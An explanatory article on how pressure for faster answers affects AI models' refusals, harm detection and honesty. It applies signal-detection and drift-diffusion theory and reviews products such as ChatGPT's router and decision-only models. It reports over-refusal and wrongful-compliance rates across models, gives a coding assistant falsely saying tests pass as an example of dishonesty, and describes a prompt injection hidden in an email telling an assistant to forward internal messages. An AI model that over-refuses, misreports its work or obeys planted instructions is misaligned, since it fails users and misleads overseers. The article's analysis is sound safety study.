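# Fast answers and careful judgment: how latency pressure affects refusals, harm detection and honesty in AI models

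## What changes inside a model when it is made to answer faster?

Latency is the time between a request and a usable answer or action. For a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it ranges from a fraction of a second to several minutes. Much of that variation comes from reasoning, which is text the model writes for itself before it answers and which users often never see. AI companies compete on speed, and having a model reason less is one of the simplest ways to make it faster. The resulting loss of quality is easy to measure on a maths problem, but harder to measure on the decisions that make a model safe to use, such as whether to refuse a request, whether a web page contains a trap, or whether to admit that a claim is a guess.

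### Why reasoning takes time

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and produces the first output token. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until a special token ends the text. The model can therefore process a thousand-token prompt in roughly one pass but needs a thousand passes to write a thousand-token reply. On each of those passes, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, as Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*.

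*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of small image-and-text models, fits the total time with a straight line:

$$t \approx \alpha_p N_{\text{in}} + \alpha_d N_{\text{out}} + \beta$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_d$ are the time added by each extra input and output token, respectively, and $\beta$ is fixed overhead. An output token adds at least ten times as much time as an input token. *Cassandra* (2026) reports that decoding took 98% of the time on one consumer graphics card, even when the prompt and reply were equally long.

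Reasoning tokens are output tokens and take as long to generate as any others. An ordinary chat reply is about 500 tokens, while a reasoning trace can exceed 10,000. Arif and colleagues measured more than 99% of the time on reasoning workloads being spent on decode, the stage that generates output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, but with 5,000 reasoning tokens before it, the user waits nearly two minutes.

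A model's speed can be measured as time to first token, which is the wait before output starts, or as time to a finished answer, and the two can change independently. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform. They found that time to first token grew mainly with the length of the prompt, while time to a finished answer grew in proportion to the length of the output and hardly changed with the prompt. Time to first token is harder to interpret for reasoning models, because the user usually never sees their first token. In its developer guide to reasoning models, OpenAI suggests asking for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning, so that something appears on screen sooner. This makes the product feel faster, but the answer itself arrives no sooner.

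### Ways to be faster

The most direct way to make a model answer faster is to have it write fewer reasoning tokens. Many models now have a setting for this, usually called reasoning effort. OpenAI lists levels from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support all of them, and recommends "none" for jobs that need quick responses, such as voice and classification. Sometimes shorter reasoning barely reduces accuracy. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to choose between almost no reasoning, a little and a lot. Its average response to competition maths problems became 41% shorter, while its accuracy fell only from 0.796 to 0.782. However, maths problems have checkable answers, and nobody in this test was trying to manipulate the model.

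A second option is to use a smaller model, which has fewer weights to fetch and multiply for each token. Model size and reasoning effort can be set separately, as Raschka stresses in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, and a small model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort on some benchmarks. A smaller model therefore doesn't necessarily write out less reasoning, but it has less knowledge and does less computation per token.

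Developers can also cut the computation per token without otherwise changing the model. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and some designs loop it through the same layers several times. Skipping layers or loops saves time on every token. It also removes deliberation, but not visibly, since the written reasoning may be just as long as before.

Faster hardware and better serving software speed up answers without reducing deliberation. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a "fast mode" that runs its Sol model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, "with no change in intelligence". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same speed-up, also at double the price. Caching, which lets a server reuse its earlier work on a repeated prompt, shortens the wait for the first token. Under a fixed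 ten-second deadline, a model that writes 2.5 times as fast can fit in 2.5 times as much reasoning. A buyer can therefore infer very little from a "fast" label about how carefully the model decides.

The last things that can change are the checks around the model. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes probes that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier that can block a dangerous action before it is carried out. A check adds latency when everything else must wait for it. To save that time, a company can drop the check or let it run while the answer is already streaming to the user. The model's own judgment stays the same, but the system has no second check or gets its result late, perhaps after an agent has already sent an email.

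### Three judgments

Refusal judgment is the decision whether to comply with a request, decline it or answer it in part. Nearly everyone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix wants to avoid an accident, so the model should answer. A partial answer is often best. Anthropic describes a user who wanted a scene for a novel in which a caller lies to voters about polling places. Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well on real voters.

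Harm detection means noticing that a request, or material the model is reading, is dangerous. It is different from refusing. Suppose an assistant is summarising someone's inbox, and one email contains hidden text telling it to forward a month of internal messages to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an AI agent reads in order to misdirect it. The user's request is harmless, so the assistant has no reason to refuse it, but it has to spot the planted instruction and ignore it.

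A model is honest when its statements match the information it has, including how uncertain it is. If a programmer asks a coding assistant whether the tests pass and the assistant never ran them, answering "yes" is dishonest, even if the tests would have passed. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but not dishonest.

### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

A model can answer a request that it should have refused, which is wrongful compliance, or refuse a harmless one, which is over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives examples of both. DeepSeek-R1-7B listed the benefits when asked why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. Llama-3-8B declined a request for help with a website hosting debatable content, with a focus on free speech.

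Across the 21 openly available models in the audit, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost unrelated to the rate of complying with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03), so a refusal rate alone is almost no guide to a model's judgment. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

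Signal detection theory, a tool from psychology, makes this precise. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use it in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $FA$ the share of harmless ones it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

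The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and the second, $c$, measures its bias against refusing requests of either kind.

A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones might, after a change by its maker, refuse 92% and 24%. The maker could truthfully report that wrongful compliance had fallen by more than half. But $d'$ is about 2.1 in both cases, so the model is refusing more often without being any better at recognising harm. Refusing every request would bring wrongful compliance to zero without requiring any judgment.

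Real interventions often shift $c$ more than $d'$. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) across 13 models, and the type of prompt had a much larger and more consistent effect on $c$ than on $d'$. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that pushing a Qwen model's internal activity in the direction associated with refusing cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. If anything short of a full answer to a harmless request counts as a refusal, $d'$ rose only from about 0.6 to 0.8, so most of the apparent safety gain came from refusing more often overall. Reasoning may act in a similar way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), switching it on did not consistently reduce both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests in any of the four models.

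The difference matters for frontier models as well. In a coding test in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and succeeded on 98.4% of permitted ones, against 83.6% and 99.7% for Claude Opus 5. Ranked by refusals, Opus 5 looks clearly worse. Its $d'$ comes out slightly higher, roughly 3.7 against 3.4, if every failure on a permitted request counts as a refusal. (That gap rests on a handful of failures, so "about level" is the fairer reading.)

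Refusing more can still be the right policy where one kind of error is much worse than the other. But an operator can make a model refuse more by moving the refusal threshold, without any extra deliberation.

### Comparing like with like

The cleanest way to test the effect of deliberation is to run the same model weights on the same requests at several effort settings. Comparing a "fast" product with a "thinking" one is less clean, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and safety training.

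In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retracted their claim that reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. They had based it on three reasoning models that each scored around two points below a chat model from the same family on ten-point scales. When they later switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, none got significantly worse with it on, three got significantly better, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero.

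Comparisons between closely related models can be misleading. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 with the same size and starting point. On one set of prompts, the "Think" version gave unsafe answers 15.3% of the time and the "Instruct" version 9.8%, but they were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The paper also tested Qwen3, which can run with thinking on or off, and so isolated the effect of thinking. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. This does not show that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the rate of unsafe answers leaves out refusals of harmless requests.

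A model's size can also change whether thinking makes it safer or riskier. With the same Qwen3 switch, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized ones safer and the very large one riskier. Comparing a small fast model with a large thinking one therefore mixes the effects of size and thinking.

The same-model test has its own problems. One is that setting reasoning to "off" may not stop it completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that the lowest setting on one Gemini model still involves a little reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the "none" setting. Models also adjust how much they reason within a setting, so careful experimenters record the tokens actually used instead of trusting the label. Anthropic discloses that the security firm Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models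 "without thinking" when a changed default had left thinking on.

A deeper difficulty is that developers train the effort levels. According to Raschka, researchers built Kimi K3 by training nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and merging them into one. Low effort in such a model is therefore partly a learned style, including any refusal habits learned with it, rather than simply high effort cut short. A hard token limit is closer to a true interruption, but the model may run out of tokens before it answers, and a careless scorer could count the missing answer as a refusal.

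Finally, testers can mistake the safeguards around a model for the model's own judgment. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside firms tested Claude Fable 5, one recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and another found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered about 8% of the firm's tasks in Fable's place. A tester who attributed those refusals to Fable's reasoning would be measuring the safeguards instead.

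## What does the theory of speed and accuracy predict?

The measures $d'$ and $c$ describe a model's refusals at one level of effort, but they don't predict how those refusals change when the model has less time. The best-developed theory of such changes comes from wartime work in statistics and from laboratory psychology. It applies to any person or machine that chooses between two answers as evidence arrives gradually.

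### Wald's test

A factory inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods can test one item at a time. Testing a fixed number of items wastes effort whenever the first few are enough to decide. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes what statisticians call the sequential probability ratio test, in which the inspector first chooses which risks of error to accept, then tests items until the evidence is strong enough to act on.

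Applied to a request that may be harmful, the rule works as follows. For each clue $d_i$, the decider asks how much more often that clue turns up in harmful requests than in harmless ones, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total:

$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(d_i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(d_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The decider refuses when the total reaches an upper threshold, complies when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise looks for another clue. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmless requests that one is prepared to refuse and $\beta$ the share of harmful ones that one is prepared to answer. The thresholds are then approximately

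$$\text{refuse at } \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{comply at } \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

If both rates are 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. A clue three times as common in harmful requests adds 1.10, so three such clues in a row bring the total to 3.30 and the decider refuses. A clue half as common in harmful requests subtracts 0.69.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer clues on average. A decider that already follows the rule can therefore go faster only by accepting more errors or by finding better clues. (A decider that doesn't follow it may have some slack, and could speed up for free.)

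### The drift-diffusion model

When the clues are tiny and arrive continuously, the running total becomes a jittery line that wanders towards one threshold or the other. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff used this process to explain how people make quick choices, and the result is now called the drift-diffusion model. In a small interval $dt$, the total $x$ changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

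The drift rate $v$ is the average movement towards the right answer per unit of time. The second term is random noise of strength $s$. The decision ends when $x$ reaches $+a$ (right) or $-a$ (wrong). *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* (Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj, 2018) explains that each part corresponds to something in Wald's test. The starting point is the belief held before any evidence, the drift is the evidence expected from each new sample, and the thresholds are the certainty required to decide.

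For a decider that starts midway between the thresholds, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the error rate and the mean decision time:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

By the first formula, the odds of being right are $e^{2va/s^2}$ to 1, so doubling the threshold $a$ squares the odds. In the second formula, $a/v$ is the time it would take to reach the threshold without noise. The tanh factor is always below 1 because noise carries some paths to a threshold early.

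With $s=1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 in a fairly clear case ($v=1$) cuts the error rate from 11.9% to 1.8% and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.93 time units. In a murky case ($v=0.2$), the same change cuts the error rate from 40% to 31% and lengthens the average decision from 0.99 to 3.8 time units. The murky case therefore takes more extra time for a slightly smaller drop in errors.

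### People told to hurry

Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, ran one of the classic tests. Three students judged whether speckled squares were bright or dark, 8,160 times each. The computer drew the squares from two overlapping ranges of brightness, so nobody could be right every time. The instructions switched between speed and accuracy every 204 trials. In the speed blocks, a "too slow" message followed any response over 550 milliseconds. In the accuracy blocks, a "bad error" message followed mistakes on the most clear-cut squares.

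The students took about 400 milliseconds under speed instructions, however hard the square was, and between 500 and 900 under accuracy instructions, depending on difficulty. Ratcliff and Rouder could fit both conditions with the same drift rates by changing only the thresholds, which were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 times as far apart in the accuracy blocks for the three students. The students seem to have got equally good evidence in both conditions but collected less of it when hurried.

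The fitted values show what that did to accuracy. Take a square with a 70% chance of having come from the bright set. For one student, the formulas above give the less likely answer 19% of the time under speed and 5% under accuracy, with total response times of 0.39 and 0.66 seconds. (This leaves out variation from trial to trial, which would push both error rates up a little.)

The pattern also appears with language. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* reports that, in an experiment with spoken sentences, accuracy instructions moved the thresholds apart, while the plausibility of a sentence changed the drift. *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found strong evidence that instructions changed the thresholds and good evidence that they did not change the drift.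 The children also spent longer on the parts of the task outside the decision, such as taking in the picture and pressing the key, so not all of the extra time went on weighing evidence.

### Deadlines

So far the decider has stopped when it had enough evidence. A deadline stops it at time $T$ whatever it has, and it gives whichever answer the total then favours. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt{T}}{s}\right)$$

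where $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. The square root appears because the drift adds up in proportion to time, while random noise partly cancels itself out. With $v=1$ and $s=1$, cutting the deadline from 4 units to 1 raises the error rate from 2.3% to 15.9%.

The formula also implies that if harmful requests drift towards refusal at rate $v$ and harmless ones drift towards compliance at the same rate, then $d' = 2v\sqrt{T}/s$. Quadrupling the deadline therefore doubles $d'$, the decider's ability to distinguish the two kinds of request. A bias towards refusing or complying changes $c$ instead.

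Giving every case the same deadline uses time inefficiently. At $v=1$, a decider with thresholds at ±2 takes 1.93 units on average and errs 1.8% of the time. A decider that always answers at exactly 1.93 units errs 8.2% of the time, and would need 4.4 units on every case to match the first decider's error rate. The fixed deadline is less efficient because it spends extra time on cases that were settled early and stops too soon on the rest.

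A decider that knows a deadline is coming can do better by lowering its thresholds as time runs out. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense when there is plenty of time left, but just before the deadline very little new evidence can arrive, so a modest lead for one answer is worth acting on.

Thresholds should sometimes fall even without a deadline. According to *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019), constant thresholds are optimal when the noise and the penalty for waiting are constant and the drift can take only two values, one for each answer. If some cases are harder than others and the decider can't tell which in advance, the best thresholds change over time. A long wait without a result suggests that the case is hard and that waiting longer will help little.

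When the threshold falls over time, the slowest answers are the least reliable, even among equally difficult cases. The odds that an answer is right are $e^{2vb/s^2}$ to 1, where $b$ is the height of the threshold when the answer is given. With $v=1$ and $s=1$, answers are right 98% of the time when the threshold is at 2, but only 73% of the time when it has dropped to 0.5. Human data don't settle how common falling thresholds are, and researchers still fit versions with fixed and with falling thresholds side by side, as Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) note in *CogFormer*.

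### When one error is worse than the other

Wald's thresholds can be asymmetric. Suppose an operator will accept refusing 10% of harmless requests but answering only 1% of harmful ones. The refusal threshold is then +2.29 and the compliance threshold is −4.50. The decider needs about twice as much evidence to comply as to refuse, so it will be slower to answer harmless requests than to refuse harmful ones.

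How common each kind of request is matters as well. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the best place to start, measured towards refusal, is

$$x_0 = \frac{s^2}{2v}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With 1% of requests harmful and $v=s=1$, the start is at −2.30, already past a compliance threshold of −2. A decider that treats both errors as equally bad should then comply with everything immediately, since it would be wrong 1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for decisions made at the threshold. According to Bogacz and colleagues, whenever one answer is common enough, the strategy that earns the most reward is to skip the evidence and always give that answer.

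The obvious remedy is to weight errors by how serious they are. If one request in 100 is harmful and one wrongful compliance is as bad as 99 over-refusals, the rarity of harm and its seriousness cancel out, and a decider with no evidence has no reason to favor complying or refusing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a ratio that somebody has to choose. An operator who measures only the overall error rate has in effect set that ratio to one.

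The best starting point also depends on how quickly decisions follow one another. Bogacz and colleagues simulated choices between two equally common answers, one of which earned a bigger reward. The best starting point was closer to the more rewarded answer when decisions came quickly. At the fastest pace, it was twice as far from the middle as at the slowest.

### The most right answers per hour

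Where should the thresholds be, if nobody has fixed the acceptable error rates? One answer is to maximise the reward rate, which is the number of right answers per unit of time. Let $D$ be the time that each decision takes up apart from the deciding itself, including the wait for the next case. Bogacz and colleagues show that there is always exactly one best threshold. With $s=1$ it satisfies

$$e^{2va} - 1 = 2v^2\left(D - \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

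For $v=1$, a threshold of 1 is best when $D$ is about 4.2 time units, and a threshold of 2 is best only when $D$ is about 29. If cases arrive quickly, a mistake matters little because another chance to be right comes soon.

For safety decisions, this has the uncomfortable consequence that a decider maximising right answers per hour should hardly think about the hardest cases at all, since it can get more right answers by moving on to other cases. If $D$ stays at 4.2 and all the cases are murky, with $v=0.2$, the best threshold falls to 0.4, the average decision takes 0.16 time units instead of 0.76, and 46% of the answers are wrong. Even at the difficulty where deliberation lasts longest, the optimal decision time is only about a fifth of $D$, and about 18% of cases are decided wrongly.

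That optimum assumes that an error loses only the reward and the time spent. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse versions in which errors carry an added penalty, and there the best threshold rises with the size of the penalty. They also note that, when the optimum is uncertain, setting the threshold too high loses less reward than setting it too low. In the example with $v=1$ and $D=4.2$, a threshold 0.5 too low reduces the reward rate by 7%, while one 0.5 too high reduces it by 3.5%.

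### Predictions for a model judging requests

Now suppose that a language model weighing a request behaves like this decider, and that pressure for speed halves its thresholds from 2 to 1. With $s=1$ and no initial lean, the formulas give these results for requests of varying clarity:

| Drift $v$ | Errors, $a=2$ | Errors, $a=1$ | Mean time, $a=2$ | Mean time, $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (obvious) | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
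| 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 1.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 3.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 (murky) | 31.0% | 40.1% | 3.80 | 0.99 |
| 0 (no evidence) | 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 (misleading) | 69.0% | 59.9% | 3.80 | 0.99 |

**Time pressure adds the most errors in moderately ambiguous cases.** The increase peaks at 15 percentage points, at a drift of around 0.5, and is smaller for the most ambiguous cases. The requests most at risk are those that look ambiguous at first but would become clear with more thought, such as the scene for a novel whose phone script would work on real voters.

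Time pressure raises the error rate on obvious cases only from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 56, but these cases may be far more common than middling ones. If there are ten obvious requests for every middling one, the obvious ones account for slightly more than half of the extra errors.

**Under haste, the starting point decides.** Suppose that training has left a model leaning towards compliance, so that it starts at $x_0=-0.5$ with refusal at $+a$. For a harmful request with drift $v$ towards refusal, the chance of wrongful compliance is

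$$\frac{e^{-2v(a+x_0)/s^2}-e^{-4va/s^2}}{1-e^{-4va/s^2}}$$

With $v=1$ and thresholds at ±2, the model wrongly answers 4.9% of harmful requests and refuses 0.6% of harmless ones. When haste lowers the thresholds to ±1, it answers 35.6% of harmful requests and refuses 3.2% of harmless ones. Without the lean toward answering, both error rates would rise to 11.9% at ±1. With the opposite lean, the rates for the two kinds of error would be swapped.

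Two models could therefore respond to the same time pressure in opposite ways, one by refusing too much and the other by complying too much. A small bias toward refusing or complying that careful testing at high effort barely detects could become the main influence on responses at low effort. In the audit described earlier, Llama-3-8B refused far more harmless requests than DeepSeek-R1-7B and answered far fewer harmful ones. If that difference comes from the models' starting points, time pressure should widen it.

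Response times can help show why errors occur. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, explain that the starting point varies a little between decisions, which matters most when the thresholds are close together. Decisions that start near the wrong threshold reach it quickly, so errors tend to be faster than correct answers. When the thresholds are far apart, differences in difficulty matter more, and errors tend to be slower. Ratcliff and Rouder illustrate this with two kinds of case, one answered in 400 milliseconds with 95% accuracy and the other in 600 with 80%. Most of the errors come from the harder kind, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491. If a hurried model's wrongful compliances come early, its initial lean is the likelier cause, whereas late ones probably mean that the requests were hard.

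**More time does not help when the drift is zero or points the wrong way.** A careful parent and a would-be poisoner can ask about cleaning products in identical words. If nothing in the text distinguishes them, more thought won't either, so it is sensible to apply a policy at once. In a disguised request, the evidence misleadingly favors compliance. In the last row of the table, doubling the thresholds raises the error rate from 60% to 69%, because the decider gathers more misleading evidence and becomes more certain of the wrong answer.

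When drift varies across requests, some requests will usually have negative drift, meaning that their evidence tends to point to the wrong answer. Waiting longer brings the error rate closer to the share of these misleading requests, but never below it. If drift follows a bell curve with mean 1, that share is 2.3% when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 15.9% when it is 1.

Longer reasoning can therefore appear to do nothing in a test when it helps on some requests and hurts on others. In a benchmark with equal numbers of fairly clear requests ($v=1$) and misleading ones ($v=-0.2$), doubling the thresholds cuts errors on the clear requests from 11.9% to 1.8% and raises them on the misleading ones from 60% to 69%. The overall error rate falls from 35.9% to 35.4%, which most experimenters would report as no effect.

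### Does rereading a prompt supply evidence?

All of these predictions depend on a steady supply of new, noisy and independent evidence. When someone watches a screen of moving dots, each new frame is another sample of the same underlying motion. But a model has the whole prompt from the start, and rereading it provides no new samples.

The psychologists Ratcliff and McKoon would apply the model only to single-stage decisions with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it doesn't cover. Ratcliff and Rouder suspect that much longer decisions consist of several attempts, each perhaps with different information and different thresholds. Other researchers have applied this family of models more widely, and *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (Dao, Gunawan and colleagues, 2023) lists applications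 to consumer choices and to patients' preferences in health care. But a good fit to slower human choices doesn't show that the theory holds for a neural network writing text.

Reasoning arguably supplies something like evidence. Working through a request can bring up considerations that didn't affect the model's first reaction, such as a relevant fact, a second reading of an odd phrase or a way the answer could be misused. Sampling tokens at random also adds noise, so two runs on the same prompt can bring up different considerations.

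Independence is harder to defend, because the model generates each step from everything it has already written. If every pair of steps has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ steps are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho=0.1$, a hundred steps are worth about nine, and no number of steps is ever worth more than ten.

Reasoning that builds on itself may do worse than that. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a variant in which the running total feeds back into its own growth, at a rate $\lambda$:

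$$dx = (\lambda x + v)\,dt + s\,dW$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, an early lead grows and the first evidence counts the most. When $\lambda$ is negative, earlier evidence fades and only recent evidence matters. In both cases, more time before a deadline eventually stops improving accuracy. With $v$ and $s$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at +1 or −1, the error rate never falls below 7.9%. A model that decides in its first sentence that a request is innocent, then spends a page elaborating on that decision, would resemble the case with positive $\lambda$, but this analogy needs testing on actual reasoning traces.

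For some requests, evidence doesn't build up gradually. If the harmful part is encoded, an AI model may get no useful evidence until it has decoded the last word, and then get all of it at once. Stopping the reasoning slightly early would remove all of its value, whereas the diffusion model predicts a small loss.

The theory has only two thresholds, so partial answers complicate it further. Psychologists model choices among three or more options as a race between several totals. Wald's guarantee does not apply to these models, and Bogacz and colleagues show that even with two options, a simple race between independent totals is slower than the diffusion model at the same error rate.

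Each of these possibilities would produce a different curve of $d'$ against reasoning length when one model judges the same requests at several lengths. If the reasoning steps provide independent evidence, $d'$ should grow roughly with the square root of the length. If the steps are correlated or self-reinforcing, $d'$ should level off early, and if a request needs decoding, $d'$ should jump.

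## Where does the pressure for speed come from, and what has it changed?

How long a model deliberates before answering is largely a product decision, made by companies that track how often people return. Web companies learned early that even short delays reduce use. Jake Brutlag's *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (2009) reports experiments in which Google delayed results for some users and counted their searches. Delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds cut searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6% over four to six weeks. The effect grew with exposure. People with the 400-millisecond delay searched 0.44% less in the first three weeks and 0.76% less in the next three. They still searched 0.21% less in the five weeks after Google removed the delay.

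A reasoning model can keep someone waiting hundreds of times as long as that. The findings about search don't scale linearly to such waits. At the same rate, a one-minute wait would cut use by nearly 90%, yet plenty of people use models that take minutes. But the findings do explain why a company would check its usage figures as soon as its product became slower.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a component that decides which model handles each query. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described GPT-5 as a network of models, some cheap and fast and others slower and stronger. The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess".

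Soon after the launch, Altman said the router had raised use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Few free users had used a reasoning model when they had to pick one themselves, so the default seems to matter far more than the available options.

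In December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 Go plan. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, and they had to select a reasoning model themselves if they wanted one. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. WIRED reported the change, and a source familiar with the situation said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question.

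This is the most direct evidence that an AI company loses users when its answers are slow, but it is thin because it rests on one unnamed source and includes no figure for the size of the drop. The router also had problems unrelated to waiting. Goldman reported in the router's first week that users were angry about losing older models, which some of them had treated as friends or therapists, and about having no control over which model they got. OpenAI said at the time that it had fixed bugs in the routing.

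Reasoning tokens use hardware as well as time, so a company would make much the same change to cut costs as to cut waiting. Only subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router, which suggests that cost played a part, although people who pay more may also be more patient. OpenAI said the reason was that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

OpenAI also added an "Answer now" button, which cuts off a model's reasoning and produces an immediate response. This resembles the deadline in the theory of speed and accuracy, with the user choosing when it falls. If the theory applies, a model interrupted early will rely more on any initial bias. A hasty answer about holiday plans affects only the user, but someone making a harmful request can use the same button and might benefit from a hasty judgment.

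### Paying for the same answer sooner

The fast modes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell at double the price are better evidence of demand, because customers who buy them get little besides speed. They also show that some of the pressure for speed leads to changes in hardware and serving. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in August 2026 the company extended its fast mode to very long prompts on all three GPT-5.6 models.

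The pressure for speed also affects training. According to OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), each generation since GPT-5 has been designed to handle longer tasks with fewer tokens. A model can save tokens harmlessly by repeating itself less, but it can also save them by skipping a second look at an odd request, which might matter a great deal. Both reduce the token count, so a developer has to test which one happened.

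### Models that only decide

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began selling decision models, which return a choice or a probability at once, without written reasoning. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) explains the market for them: much of the AI inside business software sorts support tickets, flags odd transactions or chooses which model should handle a request, and many firms do this by having a language model write text and then converting that text into a label.

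TypeSafe AI, a startup founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released the first of these products, Jev, on 15 September 2026. A developer sends it some material and a list of questions. For each question, Jev gives a yes-or-no probability, a score on an ordered scale or a choice from a list. *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list can have up to 255 options. Jev writes no tokens and answers all the questions in parallel.

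*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. The name "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, intuitive judgment.

OpenAI followed in October with the Decisions API, built on its GPT-6 Luna model. It offers the same three types of answer and also accepts images. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked it whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

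Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 the same month. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model with 9 billion weights, to score a fixed set of answers in a single pass.

All the speeds below are the vendors' own figures.

| Product | Claimed speed | Price per million input tokens |
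|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70 to 500 milliseconds; up to 194 times as fast as language models | $0.042 |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | up to 10 times as fast as GPT-6 Luna writing text | $0.10 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | about 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol at the median | $0.042 |

The ratios are not comparable because each vendor chose a different baseline. OpenAI measured against its own Luna, and Microsoft measured against GPT-6 Sol. TypeSafe's ratio of 194 comes from its own workflow tests, and Ibryam (2026) notes in *Jev and LLMs* that the company places such gains at the high end of what it expects in practice.

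TypeSafe and OpenAI charge nothing for output, so the price of a check depends on the length of its input. At 2,000 input tokens per check, a dollar buys roughly 12,000 checks with Jev and 5,000 with OpenAI.

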